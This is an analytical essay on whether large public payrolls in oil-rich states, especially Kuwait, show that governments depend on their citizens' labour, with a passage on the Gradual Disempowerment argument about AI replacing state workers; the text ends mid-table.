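# Public employment as a sign of how far a state depends on its citizens

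## What does it mean for a state to depend on its citizens' work?

Public employment is paid work for the state, in ministries, schools, hospitals, courts and municipal offices. Governments treat their citizens as well as they do partly because they need them. A government that cannot run its offices without its own citizens has to keep enough of them educated, healthy and willing to work, and those whose absence would hurt it have bargaining power. By that reasoning, a large public payroll should be a good sign for citizens.

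A large public payroll is weaker evidence that a state depends on its citizens' work than it seems, because the payroll can grow while the state's need for the people on it shrinks. Governments create jobs for many reasons besides getting work done. The evidence is least reliable in countries that depend on oil revenue. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people fare without ordinary jobs, reports that in 2001 most Gulf states employed over 60% of their national labour force in the public sector. It would be odd to conclude that these governments needed their citizens' labour the most.

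### What a rentier state is

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that gets most of its income from rents, such as oil sales abroad, rather than from taxing its people's work. In economics, rent is income from owning something scarce, such as a mineral deposit or a canal, not from labour or enterprise. Early twentieth-century economists used the term for European states that lent money abroad. The political scientist Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, traces its present meaning to Hussein Mahdavy, who in a 1970 study of Iran applied it to states that receive substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments".

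Middle East specialists mostly use the refined definition of a rentier state that the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi gave in *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987), a chapter of a volume he edited with Giacomo Luciani. Beblawi sets four conditions. Rent must predominate in the economy, since every economy has some rent. It must come from abroad, because residents have to be productive to pay rent themselves. Only a few people take part in generating it, while the majority distribute or spend it. The government must be the main recipient.

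The condition that only a few people produce the income matters most for public employment. By Beblawi's figures, no more than 2 to 3% of the labour force in the Arab oil states of the 1980s produced and distributed the oil wealth, which added 60 to 80% to GDP, and oil brought in more than 90% of budget revenue. A country that lives off tourism does not meet the condition, even if its beaches are natural, because most of its people work for the income. Ross similarly distinguishes minerals from crops, because mines employ few people and the state captures much of the proceeds, whereas farms employ many and the proceeds go mostly to private hands.

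The category's boundaries are unclear. Malik (2017), in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, would widen it to include foreign aid, money that workers abroad send home, and the profits that governments create for favoured firms by shielding them from competition. Remittances fit badly, since they reach households before they reach any treasury. But Malik has a good reason to widen the category, because Arab countries with little oil show many of the same symptoms as their oil-rich neighbours, and he counts an oversized public sector among those symptoms.

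### Labour, revenue and acquiescence

A state can depend on its citizens in several ways. It may need their work in order to function (labour dependence) or taxes on their income and spending (revenue dependence). Its rulers may also need citizens not to revolt, strike or withdraw support (dependence on acquiescence). In an ordinary tax-financed country, the same person often meets all of these needs. A schoolteacher, for example, teaches, pays income tax and does not revolt. A state with oil income can need less tax from its citizens while its rulers still need their acquiescence.

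A state with a large foreign income first loses its need for taxes. Luciani wrote that such a state requires no economic policy, and that "all it needs is an expenditure policy". Ross describes a political consequence he calls the taxation effect, in which a government that taxes lightly or not at all faces weaker demands to account for itself. The idea comes from the history of England and France, where subjects asked for representation when the crown asked for money. Ross examined data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and concluded that oil and mineral wealth tends to make states less democratic, but it is less certain that taxes are the link. He quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found many tax revolts in the region's history but little sign that they turned into pressure for democracy.

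A state that depends on its citizens for revenue also depends to some extent on their labour, because taxing them requires rules, procedures and a bureaucracy to apply them. MERIP's *Libya's Revolution Revisited* (1986) explains that a rentier government needs only a few professionals to negotiate with the oil companies, which then in effect collect the revenue on its behalf. Yet Beblawi observed that only socialist-oriented countries matched the Arab oil states in the number of government employees, even though the oil states favoured free enterprise. Judging by revenue collection alone, one would expect oil states to have fewer officials than other states. Some of these employees were surely necessary, since the same governments ran extensive health and education services, but it is hard to believe that all of them were.

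Many of the other public jobs probably exist to secure citizens' acquiescence. Ross's spending effect is the claim that oil money pays for patronage, which weakens demands for democracy. Matthew Gray's *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States* argues that even a very rich regime relies on some legitimacy and toleration, and that no regime can afford unlimited repression. Gray finds it too simple to conclude, as early writers on rentier states did, that a government which hands out enough can otherwise ignore society. His example is Saudi Arabia after the oil boom of the 1970s. The population had roughly doubled since about 1980, oil income per head never recovered its earlier level, and unemployment was officially around 11% but in his view 15 to 20% or more. The regime therefore had to find its citizens jobs with enough pay and prestige that they would accept them.

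A government in that position needs to employ people, which is different from needing the work they do, although both needs add people to the payroll.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Artificial intelligence has revived interest in how far states depend on their citizens' labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that people could lose control over their societies simply because institutions stopped needing them, even if machines never suddenly seized power.

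Kulveit and colleagues observe that states serve human interests tolerably well, but deny that it is in their nature to do so. Elections are the visible reason. They suspect that a less visible one may matter more: states have always needed their citizens for taxes, military service and labour "to run the economy and administration". A state that needs an educated workforce builds schools. South Korea and Taiwan did so under autocrats, and Kulveit and colleagues consider such investment a substantial factor in the democracies that followed two generations later.

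A state also relies on its citizens to administer its laws. Officials use their own judgement when they apply laws, and they sometimes object to what their superiors want. Kulveit and colleagues say that because humans staff every level, institutions stay "tethered" to human needs, whatever the constitution provides.

AI could end the state's dependence on its citizens' work, and governments would have respectable reasons to let it. Software can process cases around the clock, apply rules more consistently than clerks and, over the long run, cost less. As long as its owners can control it, it also doesn't form factions inside a ministry or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Rivalry between states adds pressure on governments that would rather wait. This could happen without anyone intending it, and public services might improve. Citizens would keep their vote but lose the leverage they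 had when the state needed their work. The paper predicts that the state will also have less need for citizens' acquiescence once AI can do the work of soldiers and police who might otherwise disobey.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from mechanism, history and analogy. They do not estimate how much of a government's responsiveness comes from its need for administrative labour rather than for taxes or votes, and it is not obvious how anyone would. Their main precedent, the rentier state, fits only in part, because oil revenue replaced taxes but oil states still needed clerks, teachers and water engineers. AI in government offices would first reduce the need for officials, and the state could go on taxing wages for years. The oil states therefore support the general principle that citizens have less voice when the state needs them less, but they offer little guidance on what happens when the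 state no longer needs their administrative work.

The precedent is also easy to exaggerate. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI models, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that live on oil rents and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is not credible for the two Gulf states. As early as 1987, Beblawi described public services in the Arab oil states as free or very cheap, and their quality as usually adequate and sometimes excellent. Citizens there have lacked political voice, but their material comfort is what one would expect if rulers did not need their taxes but still needed them to stay quiet. There is no evidence from the Gulf on whether the generosity would continue if rulers also stopped needing that quiet, because on Gray's account they have always needed it.

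### Patronage jobs and surplus jobs

Whether people got their public jobs through favour is a separate question from whether they do useful work, though writers on oil states tend to run the two complaints together. A patronage job is one that the state gives in return for political support or quiet. A surplus job is one that could stand empty with no loss of output, while a functional job is one whose work the state would have to get done some other way if the holder left. A patronage job can be either surplus or functional, and so can a job given for other reasons.

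| | The state needs the work (functional) | The state does not need the work (surplus) |
|---|---|---|
| **Political favour secured the job** | A minister's cousin gets the post of chief engineer at a desalination plant through his family, and he is the only person who can keep the plant running. | A tribal leader's son receives a desk in the culture ministry, with no tasks. |
| **Ordinary recruitment filled the job** | A nurse wins her post in an open examination, and her ward would close without her. | A typist won his post in an open examination twenty years ago. Software now does the typing, but nobody abolished the post. |

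How people were hired doesn't show whether the state depends on their work. A city's drinking water can depend on an engineer who got the job through patronage. Anyone who equates patronage with uselessness will dismiss that engineer, and will count a typist as evidence that the state needs its people because he was recruited fairly.

Beblawi's brief remarks on the civil service show how easy it is to confuse why a state hires people with whether it needs their work. He writes that every citizen without a business or a private job could legitimately hope for a government post, and that most got one. This concerns the reason for hiring. He also writes that civil servants were not very productive and usually saw their main duty as being available in the office during working hours. This comes closer to the question of need but does not settle it, because a slow official may still be the only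 one who issues building permits. The job is then functional, though the public waits longer. Beblawi does not count the posts that could have been left empty.

The sensible way to count an office's functional jobs is to find the smallest number of workers who could do the same work. Suppose ten clerks share work that six could do. Six of the jobs are functional and four are surplus, though no particular four can be singled out. Judging the clerks one at a time would make all ten seem surplus, because any one of them could leave without loss, but the work would stop if they all left.

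"No loss of output" refers to the administration's work, not to the ruler's political security. Employing the tribal leader's son may be worth his full salary to the regime if his father stays loyal. But his job reflects dependence on acquiescence, so it should count as zero in a measure of labour dependence.

### Splitting the payroll

The number of people on the public payroll, whatever they do, is the headcount. Write it as *H*, the functional jobs as *F* and the surplus jobs as *S*. Then

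*H* = *F* + *S*

and any change in headcount is the change in functional jobs plus the change in surplus jobs. Statistical offices publish *H*. Labour dependence has to do with *F*.

Suppose a country has 100,000 public employees, 70,000 in functional jobs and 30,000 in surplus ones. Over ten years the government moves permits, benefit claims and record-keeping onto software, which makes 30,000 of the functional jobs unnecessary. It dismisses nobody and hires 20,000 restless graduates for whom it has no work. The 30,000 employees whose work has gone and the 20,000 graduates bring the surplus to 80,000. Headcount has risen by 20%, to 120,000, even though functional jobs have fallen from 70,000 to 40,000. If every functional job counts the same, the state's dependence on its citizens' labour has fallen by 43%.

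Headcount rises whenever a government adds more surplus jobs than it loses functional ones, and this can continue for as long as the government has the money. Headcount can also fall without any fall in dependence. If the government in this example had begun by abolishing its 30,000 surplus jobs and changed nothing else, headcount would have dropped by 30% while its need for its workers stayed the same. Headcount sets only a ceiling on the level of dependence, because a state cannot have more functional jobs than jobs. A very small payroll would therefore indicate low dependence, provided the state had not passed the work to contractors, but a large payroll is compatible with almost any degree of need.

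The assumption that every functional job counts the same is questionable. The 40,000 who remain in the invented country may include those hardest to replace, such as the engineers who maintain the software. A walkout by a few hundred of them could do more damage than one by thousands of permit clerks would have done before. In that case, the citizens' combined leverage has fallen by less than 43%, and a small group now holds much of it.

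A good indicator of labour dependence would rise and fall with the number of functional jobs and stay the same when a government adds or removes surplus ones. It should ignore how people got their posts, so that the engineer counts and the typist does not. It should give more weight to work that the state would find slow or expensive to get done by other means. It should also count only work that citizens do themselves. Beblawi describes nationals in the Gulf who lent their names to foreign professionals for a share of the proceeds, so the person named on the licence was not the one doing the job. Kulveit and colleagues propose some political metrics, including the role of AI systems in forming policy, but these track the influence of AI more than the state's remaining need for its staff. For the invented country, a good indicator would drop by about 43% over a decade in which the official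 employment figures rose.

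## How large are public payrolls in oil-rich states, and who is on them?

At the end of June 2026, Kuwait's public sector employed 397,165 citizens, or 80.1% of the citizen workforce, according to GPA's *[Kuwait] Public-private employment divide persists* (2026), a payroll trade body's summary of a Kuwait Times article. The newspaper took its figures from the Public Authority for Civil Information (PACI), which keeps the country's population register. Kuwait is an extreme case even among oil states. Its official figures also disagree with one another, which matters to anyone who wants to use a payroll as an indicator.

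### Kuwait's competing headcounts

Kuwait's Central Statistical Bureau counted 358,100 citizens in government jobs on the same date, out of 431,385 employed citizens, according to El Balad's *المصريون في المركز الثاني.. العمالة الهندية تتصدر سوق العمل في الكويت*. That is 39,000 fewer public employees than PACI found, but a higher share of employed Kuwaitis (83%), because the bureau also found fewer Kuwaitis in work.

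Siasat's *Indians remain Kuwait's largest expat workforce in 2025* gives a lower share, nearly 76%, from an official labour market report for the end of 2025. Finance minister Yaqoub Al-Rifai gave a higher total of more than 402,000 citizens in the public sector, according to The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait assures financial stability as 2026/2027 budget targets reform and growth*.

| Who counted | Date | Kuwaitis in public jobs | Kuwaitis in the workforce | Share |
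|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACI | End of June 2026 | 397,165 | 495,697 | 80.1% |
| Central Statistical Bureau | End of June 2026 | 358,100 | 431,385 | 83% |
| Labour Market Information System | End of 2025 | About 335,000 (implied by the share) | 441,200 | Nearly 76% |
| Finance minister | 2026 | More than 402,000 | Not given | Not given |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of the public sector. At the end of 2025, government ministries employed 278,100 Kuwaitis, or 63% of those in work. The share rises to 76% if agencies with their own budgets and wholly state-owned companies are included.

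The meaning of "workforce" also varies. Madhyamam's *Indians remain Kuwait's largest expatriate community*, which also draws on PACI, puts Kuwaitis at 14.2% of 3.264 million workers, or about 463,500 people. That is some 32,000 fewer than the workforce used to calculate the 80.1% figure. If those 32,000 have no job, the state employs closer to 86% of Kuwaitis with jobs. But Arab Times' *Over 12,000 Kuwaitis are looking for employment* (2025) reports only 12,163 registered job seekers in mid-2025, more than half of them waiting for a state job, so registered unemployment cannot explain the whole difference.

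These discrepancies are tolerable when judging whether most Kuwaitis work for the state, but much more serious when judging whether the payroll is growing, because the two official counts moved in opposite directions. PACI counted 392,943 Kuwaitis in government in mid-2025, according to Zawya's *Kuwait's workforce grows by 3% amid expat labor surge*. On PACI's figures, the number rose by about 4,200 over the following year. The Central Statistical Bureau's count fell by about 17,100 over the same twelve months, from 375,205.

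### Why the wage bill is both 61% and 41% of spending

Kuwait's budget for the fiscal year from April 2026 to March 2027 sets total spending at 26.1 billion dinars, about 85 billion dollars. A government minister put the wage bill (what the state spends on its employees' pay) at 15.8 billion dinars, or 61% of the total, by one of two measures. The government expects only 16.3 billion dinars in revenue, 12.8 billion of it from oil, so wages on this measure would use up nearly all its revenue.

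Al Majalla's *Kuwait's budget deficit shrinks without public spending cuts* gives a much smaller figure from the final accounts for 2024/25. Salaries and wages came to 9.6 billion dinars out of 23.1 billion, or between 41 and 42%. The two figures almost certainly cover different things, since pay did not rise by two-thirds in two years.

The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that the Finance Ministry described the 15.8 billion as "salaries and similar expenses". This wording suggests that the figure covers more than the budget heading of employee compensation, which Arab Times' *Civil Aviation secures KD 238.5m allocation* (2026) explains as salaries and bonuses for work that staff perform during the year. Payments to people who leave the service come under another heading, social allowances. Arab Times' *Higher end of service benefits approved for Kuwaiti and expat workers* (2025) puts these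 at about 220 million dinars for 2025/26.

Pensions probably account for much more. The treasury's contribution to social security, which covers deficits in the insurance funds, rises by 741 million dinars in the new budget, according to The Times Kuwait's *Finance Ministry submits 9.8 billion dinar deficit budget as spending rises*, and that is only the increase. The larger figure therefore probably includes pension contributions and other staff costs, while the smaller one is close to ordinary pay. This is an inference, since the headings alone don't account for the whole gap of 6.2 billion dinars.

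International comparisons can hide the same difference. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviews each member country's economy, usually every year, under Article IV of its founding agreement. Its *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) puts the public sector wage bill "including allowances" at over 31% of GDP in 2024/25, the highest among the six Gulf monarchies and among the highest in the world. Kuwait's GDP was about 160 billion dollars, or 49 billion dinars, so 31% is roughly 15 billion dinars, which matches the broad measure. The 9.6 billion in the final accounts would be about 20% of GDP. Comparing the higher percentage with another country's bare salary figure would make Kuwait look more unusual than it is.

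Neither the broad nor the narrow wage bill is a good measure of how much work the state needs. If the broad one includes pension deficits, it can rise because more people have retired. The narrow one depends heavily on allowances, which make up as much as 70% of salaries. Individual ministries set these allowances with little oversight, across some 20 pay scales and 60 types of allowance. Basic pay has stayed the same for decades. The IMF attributes the 15% growth in the wage bill over five years to higher allowances as well as hiring.

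### The pay premium and the proposed hiring cap

Most Kuwaitis have good reason to prefer a government job. The IMF estimates that government jobs pay 40 to 60% more than comparable private ones. They also offer shorter hours and more security.

The gap in simple averages is much smaller. In June 2025 Kuwaitis earned an average of 1,605 dinars a month in government and 1,401 in private firms, a difference of about 15%, according to The Times Kuwait. Arab Times' *Kuwait private-sector salaries for Kuwaiti citizens jump 29.1%* (2026) reports that the private average had reached 1,433 dinars by June 2026. But the few Kuwaitis in private firms are not typical, since about a fifth of them work in finance and insurance and another 14% in professional, scientific and technical firms. A ministry clerk who moved to a private firm could not expect a banker's salary, so the premium for comparable workers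 is the better guide to what most public employees would lose by moving.

The IMF recommends raising public pay by less than inflation until the premium shrinks. It also proposes capping hiring at the number of people who retire. This would hold the headcount steady, and the share of citizens in public jobs would fall as more young Kuwaitis entered the labour market and found work elsewhere. The IMF is mainly worried about money, because the wage bill could reach 45% of GDP by 2050 if hiring continued at its current pace.

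The proposal makes sense as fiscal policy, but a cap on total headcount does not distinguish between necessary and unnecessary jobs. If a water engineer and a typist with no work retire, the government could hire two more typists and still comply. It is not clear that the government has adopted the cap. Its 2026/27 budget provides for 14,518 new jobs, though some may offset retirements. In January 2026, it did approve amendments that tie allowances to performance.

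### Citizens in ministries, foreigners in firms

In Kuwait, citizens mostly work for the state, and foreigners hold 96.4% of private-sector jobs. Another 883,308 foreigners are domestic workers, an occupation in which the Public Authority for Civil Information counts no Kuwaitis. Across government and private firms, citizens earn an average of 1,603 dinars a month and foreigners 356, according to the Central Statistical Bureau. Private employers can hire foreigners for much less, and citizens have little reason to compete for jobs at those wages.

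Many foreigners also work for the state, so the division is not complete. Kuwaitis make up 74.7% of government workers by PACI's count, which implies about 134,000 foreigners in public posts in mid-2026. The ministries alone employed 89,600 foreigners at the end of 2025, nearly a quarter of their staff. Between the end of 2023 and mid-2025, the number of foreigners in government rose by 15,899 and the number of Kuwaitis fell by 4,847, according to PACI.

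Those foreign employees are evidence of what the state needs. A ruler gains little political support by hiring someone who has no vote and whose right to stay depends on his job, so most foreigners in public posts are probably there because the work needs doing. Managers can overstaff with foreigners too, and a contractor with friends in a ministry may profit from supplying them. Still, it is hard to explain why a government with so many citizens on its payroll would recruit another 16,000 people from abroad unless it wanted skills or effort that those citizens were not providing.

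A state can therefore need labour without needing its citizens' labour. A clinic might have six Kuwaiti administrators and four foreign nurses, all public employees, and have to close if the nurses left. If two of the administrators could do all the paperwork, the clinic would need only six of its ten workers, and only two of those six would be citizens. Counting every Kuwaiti employee would make the state's dependence on its citizens look three times as large as it is. If we checked only whether the clinic needed staff, we would miss that most of the necessary staff are foreigners, who could not use their position on the citizens' behalf.

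The foreign workforce also weakens the bargaining power of citizens in functional jobs. If a Kuwaiti accountant refuses to work, the ministry may be able to recruit a replacement from Egypt or India, perhaps for less money. That would take time, and no government would readily fill every sensitive post with foreigners, but the option still limits what citizens can gain by refusing to work.

### Other countries with high oil income

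Other countries with very high oil and gas income per head have milder versions of Kuwait's division between public and private work. Eleven developing countries earned more than 3,000 dollars per person in oil and gas rent in 2011: the six Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), Libya, Gabon, Equatorial Guinea, Brunei, and Trinidad and Tobago. In the ten with usable employment data, citizens in public jobs outnumbered those in private jobs by more than two to one on average. Elsewhere, in rich and poor countries alike, the usual ratio is one public employee to four or five private ones.

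The cut-off of 3,000 dollars is arbitrary, but moving it to 2,000 or 4,000 does not materially change the results. The age of the data is a bigger problem, since the employment figures come from various years before 2018. One or two extreme countries can also strongly affect an average of ratios. Some countries are exceptions to the general pattern. Equatorial Guinea's rulers have not shared the oil money through mass public hiring or most other means. Trinidad and Tobago has a large public sector but few migrant workers, so its citizens do the low-wage private jobs that foreigners do in the Gulf.

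At the end of June 2026, the Omani government employed 392,962 of the 896,370 Omanis with jobs, or 44%, according to People Matters' *Oman's private sector drives Omani employment growth as jobs rise 8.6%*. Private firms employed almost 49,000 more citizens than the government did. Over the year, the number of Omanis employed grew by 0.5% in government and 8.6% in private firms. In Kuwait, the Central Statistical Bureau counted nearly five citizens working in government for each one working outside it. Both countries are Gulf monarchies with oil income, so oil alone is unlikely to determine the size of the public payroll.

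Saudi Arabia and the UAE have the same gap in pay. In early 2017 Saudi citizens earned an average of 2,800 dollars a month in government and 2,000 in private firms, where foreigners earned 1,000. In 2009 Emirati citizens averaged 5,400 dollars in government and 3,600 in private firms, where foreigners earned 700. More recent Saudi budget figures suggest that pay takes a smaller share of government spending there than in Kuwait. Employee compensation, social benefits and subsidies together take about 51% of Saudi spending, or 733 billion riyals, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *51 % من الإنفاق في الميزانية السعودية للأجور والمنافع الاجتماعية والإعانات*, while wages and subsidies take 76% in Kuwait. The categories do not match exactly, but a modest mismatch would not explain so large a difference.

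The state also employs a larger share of working citizens than of all citizens, because many citizens have no job. Ata reports in *Saudi unemployment falls to 6.4% in Q1 2026* that 45.8% of Saudis of working age had a job. Even if the state employed most of them, it would not employ most Saudi adults.

Qatar and Bahrain both belong to the high-rent group. In the IMF's comparison of the Gulf monarchies, both spend a smaller share of GDP on government pay than Kuwait does, so their budgets can't be inferred from Kuwait's.

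Iraq's government, like Kuwait's, depends on oil income, but it has to divide that income among more than forty million people. In 2011, its oil rents were between 500 and 3,000 dollars per person. In the countries in that range with figures from the period, public employees never made up more than a third of the workforce. Even a government that wants to employ everyone may lack the money. Iraq also lacks the Gulf's huge foreign workforce, so its citizens do most of the private-sector jobs. Differences between Iraqi and Kuwaiti public payrolls therefore partly reflect who fills those jobs.

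### Norway

A large public payroll in an oil-producing country is not enough to show patronage. Norway has high oil income, and roughly three in ten of its workers are public employees, well above the one in five or six that is usual in rich countries. Yet few people would call these jobs a way of sharing out oil money.

Most Norwegian public employees work in hospitals, schools, care for the elderly and other local services. Many other rich countries provide the same services through private firms or insurers, or leave them to unpaid relatives, so part of Norway's high headcount comes from the state employing people whose work would be needed anyway. The government also puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, spends only a limited part of the fund each year, and pays for most services by taxing residents. Norwegian citizens therefore both staff the state and pay taxes to it,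 and a municipality that hired people with nothing to do would have to justify this to the residents paying for them.

In Norway, the number of public jobs mostly depends on decisions about services, whereas governments in the high-rent states have often created jobs because another group of young people was about to look for work. The contrast is not absolute. Kuwait also has schools and hospitals to staff, and its education and health ministries are large employers. Norway surely has some surplus jobs, as all large organisations do.

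### The limits of the figures

Kuwait's data are poor even for things that statistics can measure. The IMF says the country's statistical capacity "has weakened further from a low base" since the pandemic. The Central Statistical Bureau has not carried out its annual survey of establishments since 2019. The published fiscal accounts leave out the sovereign wealth fund's investment income and the profits that state-owned companies transfer. The bureau is working on these problems with help from the IMF and regional bodies.

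The IMF states that about 80% of employed Kuwaitis work for the government, but says elsewhere in the same report that the state "employs nearly all Kuwaitis". The 80% figure is a usable estimate, while the second statement would leave out at least 70,000 employed Kuwaitis who work outside government, based on Central Statistical Bureau figures.

Better surveys would show how many people the state employs and what it pays them, but not how many it needs. The evidence of overstaffing in the high-rent countries is largely anecdotal. The IMF notes that Kuwait trails its peers in education and government effectiveness despite its wage bill. That does not prove the jobs are surplus, and neither does Beblawi's description of unproductive civil servants. Kuwait promotes its staff more for years of service than for performance, which could produce poor results even if every post were necessary.

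Kuwait's statistics office and its finance minister give counts of the public payroll for 2026 that differ by about 44,000 people, so even the upper limit on the number of citizens in functional jobs is uncertain by that amount.

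## Why do rulers hand out jobs instead of cash?

Public jobs are an expensive way to share out oil money. Suppose a Kuwaiti could earn 1,000 dinars a month at a private firm, doing work worth that amount, but the government gives him a surplus job at 1,500 dinars instead. If he had worked at the firm and the government had given him 500 dinars a month in cash, his income would have been the same and the treasury would have saved 1,000 dinars a month, the value of the work he gave up.

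Mata Lorenzo (2022) recalls in *Essays on Oversized Public Employment and Rentier States* that, while advising the Saudi labour ministry as part of a World Bank team between 2011 and 2013, she wondered why the kingdom had not moved to social transfers. Several economists argue that a job gives a ruler something cash does not, though they disagree about what.

### A promise that both sides can believe

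A voter who is paid cash before an election can still vote for someone else, and a politician who promises to pay afterwards can win and keep the money. Robinson and Verdier, in *The Political Economy of Clientelism*, argue that a public job solves both problems. (Clientelism is the exchange of favours for political support.) In a 2002 draft with the same title, they called a job a "credible, excludable and reversible method of redistribution".

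A job is excludable because a patron can give it to a supporter and withhold it from the neighbours, which he can't do with a road. It is reversible because the holder can lose it, and he has a reason to keep his patron in power if another politician would give the job to someone else. The promise of a job is also credible because employees whom nobody can watch closely tend to slack unless they are paid enough to fear losing the job. A politician who wants them to work will therefore keep their pay high after the election, in his own interest, but he has no such reason to keep a promise of cash.

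This account of credibility works only if the politician benefits from the work, since there is no reason to pay an employee extra to prevent slacking if he has no tasks. It therefore fits patronage jobs that involve some real work better than it fits the tribal leader's son who has nothing to do at the culture ministry.

Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2013), in *Political foundations of the resource curse*, simplify their 2006 model to ask how many people a politician with oil money would hire. The government's only income is from oil, and the politician keeps whatever he does not spend on wages. Before an election he hires *G* people at a wage *W*, which they accept because it is more than they could earn privately. His chance of winning, Π(*G*), rises with the number he hires. Public employees produce nothing in this model, so every job is surplus by assumption.

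If *V* is the oil income that will be available after the election, the politician hires until

Π′(*G*) × (*V* − *WG*) = (1 + Π(*G*)) × *W*

The left side is the benefit of one more job, which is the increase in his chance of winning, Π′(*G*), multiplied by what office will be worth to him after he has paid the wages. The right side is the cost of that job, which is the salary he pays for certain before the election and again afterwards if he wins.

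Suppose there are 100,000 voters and a job costs 20,000 dollars in each period. The politician has a 40% chance of winning if he hires nobody, and every 1,000 jobs add one percentage point. If he expects 3.6 billion dollars of oil income after the election, he hires 20,000 people, which gives him a 60% chance of winning. Office is then worth 3.2 billion dollars to him after wages, so one more job, which raises his chances by a thousandth of a percentage point, has an expected gain of 32,000 dollars. Its expected cost is also 32,000 dollars, because he pays the salary once before the election and again afterward if he wins. If he expected 4 billion dollars of oil income instead, he would hire 30,000 people. An 11% rise in future oil income therefore increases the payroll by half, although the state needs no more work done. If he expected less than 2.8 billion dollars, he would hire nobody.

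A rise in the oil price that the politician expects to last therefore increases hiring. According to Robinson and colleagues, a temporary rise reduces hiring because he pumps more oil while the price is high. That leaves less oil for whoever wins the election, so the politician spends less on trying to win. If governments hire heavily in every boom, either they mistake each boom for a lasting change or something else causes the hiring.

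In their 2006 model, Robinson and colleagues also tried to explain why a re-elected politician would keep his clients on the payroll. They assumed that he cares to some extent about the welfare of people in his own group. They concede that their formula for his welfare counted a cost of dismissal even for people the government had never hired, and that their solution fails once this error is corrected. They suggest Robinson and Verdier's mechanism as a possible replacement. The hiring condition still holds only because the simpler model assumes that the politician keeps his clients.

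All this fits an elected politician with rivals better than a Gulf monarch. Robinson and colleagues reply that dictators need support too, and use the same methods to get it. But a job binds its holder to a patron only if the holder might lose it under someone else. Mata Lorenzo reports that in Venezuela in 2015, the government forced several public employees to vote in the ruling party's primary elections by threatening to dismiss them. In the Gulf, by Beblawi's account, most citizens who hoped for a government post got one, so holding a post does not mark anybody as a supporter. A ruler could also attach conditions to a monthly cash allowance and stop paying it to his opponents. Reversibility is therefore a weak reason to prefer jobs, and much of the argument has to depend on credibility.

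### Jobs as hidden redistribution

A politician may also prefer jobs because voters do not recognise them as handouts. In *Redistributive Public Employment* (2000), Alberto Alesina, Reza Baqir and William Easterly found that American cities had more public employees where incomes were more unequal and the population was more ethnically divided. As Mata Lorenzo summarises their explanation, city politicians want to direct money to groups that middle-class voters would refuse to support openly. A city that hires fifty extra street cleaners gets somewhat cleaner streets, and an outsider can't easily tell how many cleaners it needed.

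The correlation could also arise because unequal and divided cities need more police officers and social workers, in which case some of the extra hiring is for necessary work.

Concealment is also a doubtful motive in the Gulf, where few citizens pay taxes that they could resent seeing spent on others, and where rulers like to advertise their generosity. It makes more sense if the truth is being hidden from the recipient, since an official with a title and an office need not think of himself as living on a handout. Gray's point that Saudis wanted prestige as well as pay suggests something similar. If an official values his title enough, a grant that left him equally satisfied might cost the treasury more than his salary, and the choice of jobs over cash would not be puzzling.

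### Jobs or repression

Ali and Elbadawi (2012), in *The Political Economy of Public Sector Employment in Resource Dependent Countries*, start from a ruler who fears a revolt rather than an election. In their simplest model, the government hires *L* of its *N* citizens at a wage *w*, and citizens compare their chance of a public salary with what they could gain by seizing the oil income, *R*. If a revolt succeeds with probability *p*, they stay quiet as long as

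*wL*/*N* ≥ *pR*/*N*

The ruler hires just enough people to meet this condition, so the share of citizens on the payroll is (*p*/*w*) × (*R*/*N*). This share rises in proportion to oil income per head.

Ali and Elbadawi then let the ruler hire security forces, which make a revolt less likely to succeed. They assume these forces cost a fixed share of oil income, because the ruler has to pay armed men enough that they don't seize the oil themselves. They also assume that citizens judge a revolt by how much they would value democracy, regardless of the oil's value, since ordinary people may not know the state's income.

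Suppose each citizen values democracy at 3,000 dollars, and a revolt has a 60% chance of success, or 20% if the ruler has security forces. Without the forces, he has to spend 1,800 dollars per citizen on public salaries to prevent a revolt. With them he has to spend only 600, which saves him 1,200. The forces cost a tenth of oil income, so the two strategies cost the same when oil income is 12,000 dollars per head. At 5,000 dollars per head, the forces cost 500 per citizen, and he is better off with repression and a small payroll. At 20,000 they cost 2,000, and he is better off relying on jobs alone.

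The model plausibly explains why a ruler with a lot of oil and few citizens would be generous, but not why he would give them jobs. A cash payment of 1,800 dollars to every citizen would prevent a revolt just as well. Ali and Elbadawi assume that rulers share the money through the payroll, and cite Alesina, Baqir and Easterly for evidence that politicians like to disguise redistribution.

### Hiring that feeds on itself

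Rulers may never compare jobs with cash. *Public sector employment, rent seeking and economic growth* (1991), by Alan Gelb, John Knight and Richard Sabot, models a government that hires workers because of political pressure. Ali and Elbadawi note that oil plays no part in the model, so the process could occur in any country where people without good jobs can make trouble.

Surplus hiring of this kind can lead to more of it. The salaries use up money that the state might have invested, so fewer productive jobs appear elsewhere and more people press the government for work. High public pay also makes it worthwhile to wait for a government vacancy instead of taking a private job. A government can give in to each new group of graduates for sensible short-term reasons and still end up with a payroll it would never have chosen. Robinson and colleagues mention a related argument by Daron Acemoglu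 and James Robinson, that inefficient redistribution helps a group hold together and so keep its political power. Public employees share an employer they can bargain with, while people who receive a grant may have little else in common.

Oil is still important on this account, because it determines how long the government can afford to go on hiring.

### The Gulf monarchies and the populous oil states

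Ali and Elbadawi compare the six Gulf monarchies with six Arab oil exporters that have much larger populations: Algeria, Egypt, Iraq, Sudan, Syria and Yemen. They measure repression with an index of political killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment that runs from 0 (most repressive) to 8 (least repressive). The figures are averages for 2000 to 2007.

| | Oil and mineral rent per person | Public wage bill per person | Score on the repression index |
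|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gulf monarchy | $11,900 | $6,000 | 6.1 |
| Median populous exporter | $532 | About $200 | 2.8 |
| Oman | $6,975 | $2,100 | 7.3 |
| Egypt | $313 | $1,900 | 2.8 |

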